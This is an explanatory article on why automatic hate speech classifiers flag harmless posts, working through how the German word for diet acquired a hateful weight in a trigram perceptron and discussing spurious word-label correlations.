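# False positives in automatic hate speech detection: how ordinary words come to be flagged

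## How a hate speech classifier decides and when its decision is a false positive

In *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter*, Jaki and De Smedt (2018) trained a program to detect hateful German tweets. The program learned to treat *Diät*, the word for a weight-loss diet, as a sign of hate. Many of the hateful tweets in its training data were complaints about a *Diätenerhöhung*, a pay rise for politicians.

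Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as one defined by race, religion or sexuality, though laws, platforms and researchers draw the line in different places. A classifier is a program that assigns texts to categories, here hateful or not hateful. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier marks as hateful, and a false negative is a hateful text that it leaves unmarked. Platforms use classifiers because no staff could read everything users post. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) took as its sample a single day on Twitter, in which users posted 375 million tweets and retweets.

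### Building a classifier

Building a classifier starts with collecting posts. Hate speech is rare enough in ordinary posts that a random sample would contain too few examples, so builders search for it. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) began with a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hateful. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used those terms and took about 25,000 tweets containing them from the users' timelines. Jaki and De Smedt searched by author instead. They hand-picked 112 far-right profiles, collected more than 50,000 of their tweets, and added 50,000 tweets by politicians and ordinary users for contrast.

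Someone then has to decide which posts are hateful. Jaki and De Smedt counted every tweet from their chosen profiles as hateful. Davidson and colleagues paid at least three crowd workers per tweet to label it as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and kept the majority's answer. They told the workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. People who label texts are called annotators, and the labelled texts are the training data.

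The classifier works on numbers, so the next step turns each text into features, which are properties it can weigh. Jaki and De Smedt mainly used runs of three letters. *Flüchtling* (refugee) becomes Flü, lüc, üch, cht, htl, tli, lin and ing. The plural *Flüchtlinge* has the same eight and one more, so what the program learns about one form carries over to the other, and to most misspellings. Davidson and colleagues used single words, pairs and triples of words, and gave more weight to terms that are frequent in a tweet but rare in the collection. They added parts of speech, a readability score, and counts of items such as hashtags and links.

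Training finds a weight for every feature. Jaki and De Smedt used the perceptron, an old, simple procedure that goes through the labelled posts one at a time. It adds up the weights of the features in a post to predict whether the post is hateful, then compares the prediction with the label. Only when the prediction is wrong does it adjust the weights of that post's features towards the right answer. After training, features that are common in the hateful posts and rare in the others tend to have high weights, whatever they mean.

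To judge a new post, the classifier multiplies each feature's value by its weight and sums the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here each x is the value of a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant that training also sets. Suppose a post has three features, each with the value 1, their weights are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.9, and b is zero. The score is 0.7. Logistic regression, the method Davidson and colleagues settled on, converts a score z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), which gives 0.67.

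Whether a post scoring 0.67 is flagged depends on the threshold, the score above which a text counts as hateful. Training does not determine this value. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 0.5 for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, and 0.7 for Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Coral, which makes comment software for newsrooms, set a default of 0.8 for Perspective API. The invented post would be flagged at 0.5 but not at 0.7 or 0.8.

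Users of Perspective have often chosen the threshold on little evidence. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that thresholds varied from study to study and that studies often did not report their choice. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such comments are abusive. A high score also does not mean that the comment is severe. The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

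### Weighted words, fine-tuned models and written rules

The classifiers described so far weigh words or letters, so anyone can read the list of weights and see which features push a post towards a flag. Their weakness is that a feature counts the same wherever it appears. Word pairs and triples capture only a little of the context.

Fine-tuned neural language models partly solve this problem. BERT, the best known, first trains on a large body of ordinary text by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. It learns to represent each word by numbers that depend on the surrounding words, so "queer" can have different representations in a film review and in a string of insults. Fine-tuning then continues the training on posts labelled for hate. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) compared 38 models. On a combined set of 48,049 posts, the BERT variant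 RoBERTa reached 91.5% accuracy, while the best of the simpler models, which use word frequencies, reached 88.6%. This gain is smaller than the difference in complexity might suggest, and a fine-tuned model still learns what counts as hate from the labelled posts.

A large language model is a general text model that can be given the moderation rule in words. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that a conventional classifier learns one fixed labelling scheme, so a change of policy can mean collecting new labelled data. With a large language model, the moderator can edit the text of the rule instead. In the set-up that Liu and colleagues describe, the input consists of an instruction, the policy and the post, and the example prompt also has room for the account's name, biography, stated country and recent posts. The model writes out its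 reasoning, gives a verdict and attaches a probability, to which the operator applies a threshold as before. ShieldGemma skips the reasoning and calculates its score from the probabilities it assigns to the answers "Yes" and "No".

Platforms are now moving in this direction, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes a written policy from the developer. But the rule does not replace training altogether. Liu and colleagues still trained their models on expert-labelled examples, though a few hundred often worked as well as tens of thousands. The model also may not apply the rule as its author meant it. Neumann (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that a prompt alone cannot fully control what a model does. Chance and Chang have some evidence for this, as adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons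 more than their verdicts.

### Counting the errors

Testing a classifier takes posts whose labels the tester already has. Each post then falls into one of four groups. The hateful ones are either flagged (true positives, TP) or missed (false negatives, FN), and the harmless ones are either flagged (false positives, FP) or passed (true negatives, TN). Three ratios summarise the counts:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged posts that are hateful
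- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags

The table applies them to an invented test of 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful and 800 harmless, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
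| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 120 | 680 | 60% | 90% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 760 | 75% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 140 | 4 | 796 | 94% | 30% | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags 160 posts. Of these, 120 are hateful, so precision is 120/160, or 75%. It finds 120 of the 200 hateful posts, a recall of 60%, and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches another 60 hateful posts but adds 80 false positives. Raising it to 0.9 nearly eliminates false positives, but the classifier then misses 140 of the 200 hateful posts. The classifier itself is the same throughout the table, and only the threshold changes.

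Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the chance that a harmless post will be flagged, which matters to the person who wrote it. A moderator reviewing a flagged post needs to know the precision, the share of flagged posts that are actually hateful, which also depends on how common hateful posts are in the stream.

The classifier built by Davidson and colleagues had an overall precision of 0.91, but for the hate speech category alone its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. Their data held 1,430 tweets labelled as hate speech, so these figures imply that the classifier caught about 870 of them and wrongly flagged some 1,100 other tweets, more than it flagged correctly. Yet the wrong flags affected only about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones. Davidson and colleagues also fitted the final model to the whole collection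 before predicting each tweet's label, so it may well do worse on new tweets.

Operators use such figures to choose the threshold. Liu and colleagues adjust theirs on a separate set of labelled posts until it meets a target for precision or recall. But no threshold works well if the classifier separates the two groups badly. Tonneau and colleagues tried every threshold on tweets in eight languages and found none that gave both high precision and high recall.

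When the classifier is a large language model, the operator may have little room to adjust the threshold. Liu and colleagues noticed that a model that reasons before answering has usually reached a verdict by the time it reports a probability, so the scores bunch near 0 and 1. To address this, they sampled several answers to the same post and averaged them. Other models return only a verdict, so the operator has no threshold to set.

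### False by which standard

All these counts depend on someone having already decided which posts are hateful. One tweet in Jaki and De Smedt's collection, for example, says that Martin Schulz, then a leading Social Democrat, should give up drinking for the good of his party. The tweet insults him, but it does not attack him for his race, religion or membership of any other protected group.

A hate speech flag on this tweet would be a false positive under the platform's rule. Twitter's policy in 2022 limited hate speech to attacks on protected groups. The guideline that Tonneau and colleagues gave their annotators did the same, with a separate label, "offensive", for other kinds of abuse. Jaki and De Smedt list the tweet under section 188 of the German criminal code, which covers defamation of politicians, so it might be unlawful without being hate speech in the platform's sense. Their own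 working definition includes lawful but offensive messages, so the flag would be correct under that definition.

The annotators' guideline can have a larger effect on the number of false positives. Of the 24,783 tweets in the published version of the Davidson data, 5.77% are labeled hate speech and 77.43% merely offensive language. Abusaqer and colleagues merged the two into one hateful class, which raised the hateful share to 83.20%. If a classifier flags a rap lyric because it contains a sexist word, the result is a false positive under the original labels but correct under the merged ones. Precision figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both defined hate speech the same way.

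Perspective measures toxicity rather than hate speech. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic when it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. A high score on the Schulz tweet could therefore be correct for toxicity but wrong for hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues found that some researchers switch between the two concepts without saying so. They also found that Jigsaw's annotators used a looser definition than the public one, which let them label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away.

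Like the guidelines, hate speech law varies. In the United States the First Amendment protects most hate speech, so most posts that a classifier could correctly flag as illegal in Germany would be false positives under US law. Platforms also set their own rules, and Jaki and De Smedt note that Facebook's only partly overlapped with what German law required it to remove.

People apply even a single agreed guideline unevenly. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet for Tonneau and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Davidson and colleagues reviewed their classifier's supposed errors, they found a few tweets that the classifier had flagged as hate and the crowd workers had missed, including one that described other people as subhuman trash. The test counted these flags as false positives because the labels were wrong.

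### What follows a flag

A flag only marks a post, and the operator decides what happens next. Jigsaw suggested using a score to warn commenters about their own wording, to help moderators find comments to review, or to let readers filter what they see. Under its 2022 policy Twitter could delete a hateful tweet, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. Some platforms also record a strike against the author, and enough strikes lead to suspension.

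Large platforms commonly have moderators review the posts that the classifier scores highest. Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, assuming that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. At that pace a false positive takes 36 seconds of a moderator's time, and if the moderator judges the post correctly, its author may never hear of the error. If a platform deletes posts on the score alone, the same error removes a harmless post and may count towards its author losing their account. A platform can therefore have good reason to set two thresholds, a low one for sending posts to a moderator and a much higher one for deleting them automatically.

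## One classifier examined: how the German word for diet came to count as hate

Jaki and De Smedt briefly mention the mistake about *Diät* as an example of how hard it is to avoid false positives. Their classifier's method is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows how a word about food can get a score from tweets about pay.

### Two meanings, one spelling

German uses *Diät* much as English uses "diet", for a way of eating that people usually adopt to lose weight. *Diäten* is the word for the pay of members of parliament. The noun has no singular in this sense, according to Verbformen's *Declension of German noun Diäten with plural and article*, an entry in an online dictionary. But the ordinary plural of *Diät* is also *Diäten*, according to the online dictionary LEO, so only context shows which sense a writer means. Verbformen mistranslates its own example of the pay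 sense, *Die Diäten sollen erhöht werden* (members' pay is to go up), as "The diets should be increased."

The two senses probably share an origin. The University of Texas at Austin's *Indo-European Lexicon* groups German *Diät* with Latin *diaeta*, a prescribed manner of living. In English, "diet" can also mean an assembly, and the word history in Merriam-Webster's *Synonyms of diet* traces both English senses to *diaeta*. In the case of the assembly sense, medieval writers took the Latin word to come from *dies*, "day", and in English it came to mean a day set for a meeting. The German sense of pay for sitting in a parliament plausibly belongs to the same line as the assembly sense. Germany's imperial constitution of 1871 expressly forbade such pay, according to a history by the research service of the Bundestag, the present parliament.

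A classifier that works on letters has only the spelling of a word and the labels on the tweets in which that spelling occurs.

### Labels that came from the account

Jaki and De Smedt collected their tweets between August 2017 and April 2018, the months around a federal election in which the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) won 12.6% of the vote. They searched Twitter for derogatory words such as racial slurs and looked at who had posted them. They kept a profile if its owner wrote vigorously about refugees and had posted at least three tweets that the researchers considered offensive or illegal. They then automatically downloaded the tweets of all 112 profiles they had kept. About half of the profiles had posted 250 tweets or fewer in the nine months. One had posted nearly 3,000, around 6% of the hateful half of the dataset.

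Of the 50,000 "safe" tweets, about 20,000 came from more than 35 elected politicians, drawn evenly from all the elected parties, presumably including the AfD. Jaki and De Smedt expected these politicians to discuss the same topics without being offensive. The other 30,000 tweets came from 30,000 different users, who wrote about family, work, holidays and so on.

So a tweet counted as hateful because of who had posted it. Jaki and De Smedt read a random 2,000 tweets from the hateful half and found that some were harmless, including one that wished somebody a nice holiday. Fewer than a tenth of the tweets were non-political, and these were less likely to be offensive, apart from those about football. Many others passed on real news of crimes by foreigners. Jaki and De Smedt do not regard citing a crime report as hate speech in itself, though they point out that these users did it repeatedly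 and only about people of foreign origin. A few months later, De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018) described eight collections, including this one, in *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, and again warned that not every message in them is hate speech.

The size of the harmless share is unknown, but a similar dataset suggests it could be considerable. Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer (2018), in *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task*, also took German tweets from the timelines of about 100 users, starting with people who regularly posted offensive ones. They labelled each tweet separately and found only about a third offensive, partly because they had deliberately added tweets by other users to balance the topics. Still, they remark that very few users post only offensive content.

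It is therefore unclear whether the pay-rise tweets were hateful. Jaki and De Smedt call them hateful, but that label was based on the account that posted them, and a complaint about politicians' pay does not by itself attack anyone for their race or religion. Some of the tweets may have been abusive in other ways. Others may have been ordinary grumbling, in which case part of the error was already in the labels before the classifier matched any text.

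### From trigrams to a score

The runs of three letters that let the classifier recognise *Flüchtling* in *Flüchtlinge* caused the trouble here. These runs are called character trigrams, and *Diätenerhöhung*, with its 14 letters, has 12 of them:

Diä, iät, äte, ten, ene, ner, erh, rhö, höh, öhu, hun, ung

*Diät* has only two trigrams, Diä and iät, and both are in this list. Anything a trigram classifier learns about them from the word for the pay rise therefore also applies to the word for diet.

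The perceptron starts with a weight of 0 for every trigram and predicts "hateful" when the weights in a tweet add up to more than zero. After a wrong prediction, it corrects every trigram in the tweet:

new weight = old weight + y × count

Here y is +1 if the tweet is labeled hateful and −1 if it is labeled safe, and the count is how many times the trigram occurs in the tweet.

Suppose that the first tweet is a hateful one about the pay rise, and that it contains the word *Diätenerhöhung* once. All the weights are 0, so the score is 0 and the program predicts "safe". This is wrong, so it adds 1 to the weight of each of the 12 trigrams. (It does the same for the tweet's other words, which the example leaves out.) After this one correction, single words have the following scores, treating capital and small letters as different characters:

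| Word | Meaning | Trigrams shared with *Diätenerhöhung* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diätenerhöhung | pay rise for politicians | all 12 | 12 |
| Erhöhung | increase | rhö, höh, öhu, hun, ung | 5 |
| Diäten | members' pay, or diets | Diä, iät, äte, ten | 4 |
| Diät | diet | Diä, iät | 2 |
| Zeitung | newspaper | ung | 1 |

*Diät* now scores 2, so a tweet consisting of that word alone would count as hateful. For now, so would a tweet consisting only of *Zeitung* ("newspaper"). The ending *-ung* is among the most common in German and occurs throughout both halves of the data, so later mistakes will push its weight down as well as up. Hardly any German words contain *iät* except *Diät* and its relatives, so the weight of that trigram depends almost entirely on tweets about politicians' pay and tweets about dieting.

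### What tweets about dieting would have changed

Now suppose the second tweet is harmless and its author is starting a diet on Monday. If the other words contribute nothing, the tweet scores 2 and the program wrongly flags it. The program then subtracts 1 from the weight of each trigram in the tweet, which brings Diä and iät back to 0. In this tiny example, that one correction is enough for *Diät* to pass with a score of 0, while *Diätenerhöhung* still scores 10 because its other ten trigrams have kept their weights.

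This is harder with real data, because the perceptron changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. If the dieting tweet had come first, it would have scored 0 and been correctly classified as safe, so the weights would not have changed. The pay-rise tweet would then have raised the weight of *Diät* to 2 as before, and only a second pass through the data could have corrected it.

Harmless tweets in the training data lower a word's weight only when the classifier gets some of them wrong, and that also depends on the other words in each tweet. If the person on a diet also mentions their holiday and their children, and these words already have negative weights that add up to −5, the total is −3. The program correctly classifies the tweet as harmless, so it makes no correction and *Diät* keeps its 2 points. A later tweet about dieting without such friendly words could then score above zero.

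Jaki and De Smedt used a variant called the averaged perceptron, which Michael Collins described in 2002. The plain perceptron keeps the weights it has after the last tweet, so the last few corrections have too much influence. The averaged version takes the mean of the weights over the whole run, so an early mistake still affects the final weights after it has been corrected. In a run of 100 tweets that starts with the pay-rise tweet, suppose the dieting tweet comes eleventh and triggers a correction. *Diä* and *iät* then each have a weight of 1 for ten tweets and 0 for the other ninety. Their averages are 0.1, and *Diät* finishes with a score of 0.2. If the dieting tweet comes seventy-sixth, *Diät* finishes with 1.5.

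All of this is a reconstruction, because Jaki and De Smedt report the error and its cause, but not the weights or how many tweets in either half mentioned diets or pay rises. Besides trigrams, their final model used single characters such as punctuation marks and emojis, pairs of characters, whole words, and pairs of words. The character pairs would have made the error worse. *Diät* contains Di, iä and ät, which also occur in *Diätenerhöhung*, so including them would raise the score *Diät* gets from the first correction from 2 to 5.

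The whole-word features could have helped. *Diät* and *Diätenerhöhung* are separate word features, so tweets about the pay rise would never raise the weight of *Diät*, while each wrongly flagged tweet about a diet would lower it. With enough such tweets, the word's negative weight would cancel the positive weights of its letters. The association survived in the trained model, so the data evidently did not contain enough of them. This is a little surprising for 30,000 tweets about everyday life, but people may tweet about their diets less than expected. The plural *Diäten* is harder still, because it is the same word feature in both senses and only word pairs could tell them apart.

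### How well the classifier did

Jaki and De Smedt tested the classifier by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 100,000 tweets into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test once. Random guessing would score 50%. The averages for several sets of features were:

| Features | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Character trigrams only | 83.12% | 82.19% |
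| With character pairs and single characters | 82.82% | 82.63% |
| With single words as well | 83.64% | 82.92% |
| With word pairs as well (the chosen set) | 84.21% | 83.97% |
| With usernames as well | 86.23% | 86.09% |

Almost all of the performance comes from the trigrams, and the other chosen features add only a point or two. Since the data was split equally between hateful and safe tweets, a precision of 84.21% and a recall of 83.97% imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 7,900 of the 50,000 safe tweets, or roughly 16%. De Smedt and colleagues note that at 80% accuracy, two in ten safe messages may be labelled as hate, which they call an ethical concern.

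The classifier in the last row of the table scored best, but Jaki and De Smedt rejected it because including usernames among the features partly turns it into a blacklist of known accounts. They admit that even without usernames, the classifier may have learned the writing style of the most prolific users. This is a real concern because one account supplies 6% of the hateful tweets and the label depends on the account. Wiegand and colleagues guarded against this problem by keeping all of a user's tweets in either the training data or the test data. Jaki and De Smedt do not mention doing so, so their cross-validation figures may overstate how well the classifier works on tweets by users it was not trained on.

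Jaki and De Smedt's four further tests, on material they had kept out of training, are more informative about false positives. Annotators picked out the 1,000 most offensive and the 1,000 least offensive tweets from the hateful collection. The classifier marked about 92% of the first group as hateful and about 76% of the second as safe. Jaki and De Smedt count both as correct, although the rule used to label the training data would have made all 2,000 tweets hateful. The result for the second group is somewhat encouraging, because a classifier that had only learned to recognise the 112 authors would have flagged far more of these tweets. But it still flagged about 240 of the 1,000 least offensive tweets.

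The other two tests used text from outside Twitter. The classifier flagged about 98% of 1,000 pages from a far-right conspiracy website, though nobody had checked the pages individually. It rated about 90% of 100 random German Wikipedia articles as safe. Wikipedia's editors require a neutral tone, so the ten or so flagged articles are probably all false positives. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such articles could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, and even 5% would be high for an encyclopedia.

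None of these figures would have revealed the problem with *Diät*. If the safe half had contained 100 tweets about dieting and the classifier had flagged every one, its false positive rate would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

### An old model, and one word

Jaki and De Smedt called their experiment basic and expected newer methods to do better. In 2018 the difference was not large. Wiegand and colleagues report that the best system in their task of separating offensive from other tweets used no deep learning (neural networks with many layers). De Smedt and colleagues got about 95% from a neural network on posts from a misogynist forum, compared with 92.5% from a perceptron. They add that the decisions of such networks are harder to explain. By 2025 the systems considered for this work in Germany had changed. In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and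 colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, Perspective API and another ready-made moderation service on readers' comments in online newspapers. A model that takes the surrounding words into account is much more likely to tell a diet from a politician's salary, so this mistake may well no longer occur.

The case is still useful because its cause is known. Jaki and De Smedt knew German, and they had included 20,000 tweets by politicians so that the safe half of the data would cover the same topics as the hateful half, but the word for diet still became associated with hate. The case is also a clear example of an error that comes from the make-up of the data, since the rule that produced it worked as designed.

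This case is weak evidence of how often ordinary words cause false positives, however. Jaki and De Smedt report that the classifier linked *Diät* to hate speech, but they do not report any flagged tweets about dieting. A tweet's score is a sum, so a positive weight on one word does not necessarily get the tweet flagged. The researchers also do not describe a systematic search for other such words, though their list of words over-represented in the hateful half includes some as ordinary as *sofort* ("immediately").

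De Smedt and colleagues found two related problems in other tools. Dictionaries that score words as positive or negative often give *apartheid* a negative score, so a neutral sentence explaining how a South African town came about after the end of apartheid counted as negative. These scores came from a word list written by people, not from training on hate speech. The second problem was in a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, which they had trained to separate left-wing from right-wing tweets. Nearly half of its labels depended on hashtags. They thought the reasoning plausible but expected the model to go out of date quickly, because popular hashtags change all the time. They could find the cause of each problem because they could inspect the tools, and they recommend pairing the more accurate but opaque models with tools that show moderators which words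 mattered.

Jaki and De Smedt wrote of the diet example that "falsely accusing weight watchers of proliferating hate speech is undesirable". Germany's Network Enforcement Act had recently begun to require social networks to review reports of illegal content within 24 hours, and Jaki and De Smedt cited cases in which the law had led to the blocking of satire. They thought that even the best systems for German would block both too much and too little without oversight, so platforms should use them mainly to support human moderators. They also thought that platforms should perhaps be stricter about posts that are offensive but lawful, which would give a classifier many more posts to classify and a vaguer standard to apply.

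## Theory: why training rewards words that only appear beside hate

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples. A word can help reduce those errors because it makes texts hateful, or because it often appears in texts that are hateful for some other reason. The labels do not distinguish the two cases, so the word gets a positive weight either way.

### How a harmless word lowers the error

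Jaki and De Smedt's published sample of words over-represented in the hateful half of their data includes *müssen* ("must"), which is not an attack on anyone. It occurs 1,264 times, and 66% of these uses are in tweets labelled hateful. Suppose a logistic regression classifier uses only this word, so it gives every tweet containing it the same probability of being hateful. Logistic regression measures error by the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the classifier gives these tweets a 0.5 probability of being hateful, the average loss is 0.693. The loss is lowest, at 0.641, when that probability is 0.66, which corresponds to a weight of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. Training therefore gives *müssen* a positive weight.

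A real classifier also uses the other words in the tweet, and if they already explain the label, *müssen* may add nothing. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked out when this happens in linear regression, which predicts a number from weighted features. In their model, the label depends only on one set of features, and a second, spurious set is merely correlated with the first. With more examples than features and no penalty on large weights, the spurious features have no influence on average. But builders usually add such a penalty because it tends to reduce errors on new data. Spreading weight across correlated features then incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it on the features that determine the label.

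Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on new data from the same source lies in a range where the spurious features have influence and a larger penalty would increase it. Their proof assumes a linear relationship and normally distributed data, assumptions that text does not satisfy. Still, it shows that tuning a classifier on held-out posts from the same collection, even when done correctly, can make it rely on the wrong features.

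### A test for single words

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language no single word should make one label more likely than another. Their example is "amazing", which appears mostly in positive film reviews. A competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and judges the sentence as a whole. They call a task a competency problem if each word, taken alone, is equally likely to come with either label, so that all the information about the label is in how the words combine. They accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the only goal is to sort reviews accurately, but they do not count it as understanding language.

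Real datasets depart from this ideal. Gardner and colleagues model this with a collector who starts from a balanced supply of tweets and discards a fraction r of the harmless ones that contain a certain word. Hateful tweets then make up 1/(2 − r) of the remaining tweets with that word. To reach the 66% for *müssen*, the collector would have to discard about 48% of the harmless tweets containing it. Collecting more tweets in the same way does not help, because the share converges on 66%.

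Their test measures how far a word's share is from one half, relative to what chance would produce:

z = (share of hateful uses − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. In a large vocabulary, some words will have uneven shares by chance, so the threshold for z has to be high. Gardner and colleagues correct for this, which gives a threshold of about 5 for the 28,000 words in one of the datasets they tested. The table applies the formula to some of Jaki and De Smedt's words.

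| Word | Meaning | Uses | Share hateful | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volk | people, nation | 518 | 90% | 18.2 |
| Muslime | Muslims | 438 | 82% | 13.4 |
| müssen | must | 1,264 | 66% | 11.4 |
| sofort | immediately | 344 | 69% | 7.0 |
| sexuell | sexual | 57 | 96% | 6.9 |
| Kopftuch | headscarf | 96 | 85% | 6.9 |
| Abschaum | scum | 69 | 77% | 4.5 |
| Nafri | derogatory term for North Africans | 21 | 99% | 4.5 |
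| (a racial slur) | black people | 27 | 85% | 3.6 |

The figures are approximate. Jaki and De Smedt probably adjusted their percentages, since no whole number of uses out of 21 gives 99%, but the table treats them as plain shares. The formula is also unreliable for words as rare as *Nafri*, and it assumes that the uses are independent, which is doubtful when one account wrote 6% of the hateful tweets.

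"Must", "immediately" and "headscarf" reach the z threshold of 5, while "scum" and two derogatory names for groups of people do not, because z grows with the number of uses. A word that occurs 1,264 times passes with a hateful share of only 57%, and a word that occurs fewer than 25 times cannot pass even if every use is hateful. The hateful share alone does not separate the words properly either, since "sexual" has a higher share than the slur and "headscarf" has the same share. Both numbers measure how unevenly a word is distributed, which can be because the word is abusive or because of who was talking about what.

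The weaker associations also affect model predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the larger of two datasets, the 50 words with the highest z for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the 50 lowest. The words with the highest z included "for", "to" and "there". One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences could differ.

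### Which correlated words are fair cues

If every word that appears more often with one label is spurious, then so is a slur, which seems wrong. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies to Gardner and colleagues with the example of a review that calls a pizza amazing. If most reviewers like pizza, both words will appear mainly in favourable reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. So "amazing" affects the label, while "pizza" is only correlated with it. It is also easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint.

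Eisenstein also shows how strict Gardner's standard is. In his toy model, reviewers praise pizza and criticise sushi, and a dataset builder can remove this link by collecting equal numbers of good and bad reviews of each. But "delicious" would still indicate a positive review unless reviewers wrote "isn't delicious" as often as "is delicious", which no real group of reviewers does. Almost every word therefore fails the standard, and he concludes that we need knowledge of the task to tell which failures matter.

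*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses two probabilities to describe how a word relates to a label. Necessity is the probability that the label would change if another word replaced the original. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the word to a text without the label would produce the label. A film director's name in a review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

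On this account *müssen* is like the director's name, but an identity term is harder to place. Replacing "Muslims" with "students" leaves "Muslims are celebrating tomorrow" harmless, but it turns "Muslims are vermin" into an insult that is no longer hate speech, because students are not a protected group. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Artists are parasites", which is dehumanising but not hateful under its definition. An identity term is therefore closer to "not" than to "pizza". A classifier needs to detect that a sentence is about a protected group, but this should raise the score only if the sentence also attacks the group. The score should not depend on which protected group it is.

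A slur is a better cue, since replacing "they" with a slur in a sentence such as "they moved in next door" is enough to make it hateful. Under Eisenstein's argument, it would therefore be a legitimate cue. Gardner's argument still applies, though, because the surrounding text can reverse the effect, for instance when a victim reports what somebody shouted. Reclaimed slurs are a problem for both views, because a member of the group and an attacker can post exactly the same words, and no combination of words in the post will separate them.

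Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, judged whether 200 word pieces strongly associated with hate speech on four platforms were authentic or spurious cues. They treated slurs, including reclaimed ones, as authentic, and words such as "muslim", "women" and "people" as spurious. Two annotators with experience of hate speech work reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.69, which rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences. Some cases remained unresolved because the annotators still interpreted the words differently.

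In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing the training data so that no word predicts the label does either too little or too much. For example, the training texts might be "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination of words as well would leave the model nothing to learn. They also think that default meanings are useful, because people rarely state the whole context. A slur with no context probably should count against a post, although this default is wrong for people who have reclaimed the slur.

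### When the topic or the speakers change

According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a spurious correlation between words and a label requires a third factor that carries information about both in the training data. In Jaki and De Smedt's data, this factor is the account, which determined the label and whose owner chose the topics, such as refugees, Muslims and politicians' pay. The link between the words and the label is real within the collection, so a classifier that uses it will do well on test tweets from the same collection.

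The link between a word and hate no longer holds when other people write the posts. A rule that flags every tweet containing *Muslime* would be right for 82% of the tweets it flags in the training data. If we applied it to the accounts of mosques and Muslim student groups, where perhaps 2 in 100 uses are hateful, it would be wrong 98% of the time. Eisenstein expects this pattern in general, because how often words appear together varies between settings far more than what the words mean. The errors therefore fall mainly on people who talk about a group without attacking it, including its own members.

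Platforms differ in the same way. Ramponi and Tonelli found that the most predictive words on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, were mainly about race, while those on the social network Gab were more about religion. On Twitter, the most predictive words included "RT", the marker for a retweet. When they averaged the scores over the four platforms, "RT" dropped out of the top ten, but "people" stayed in.

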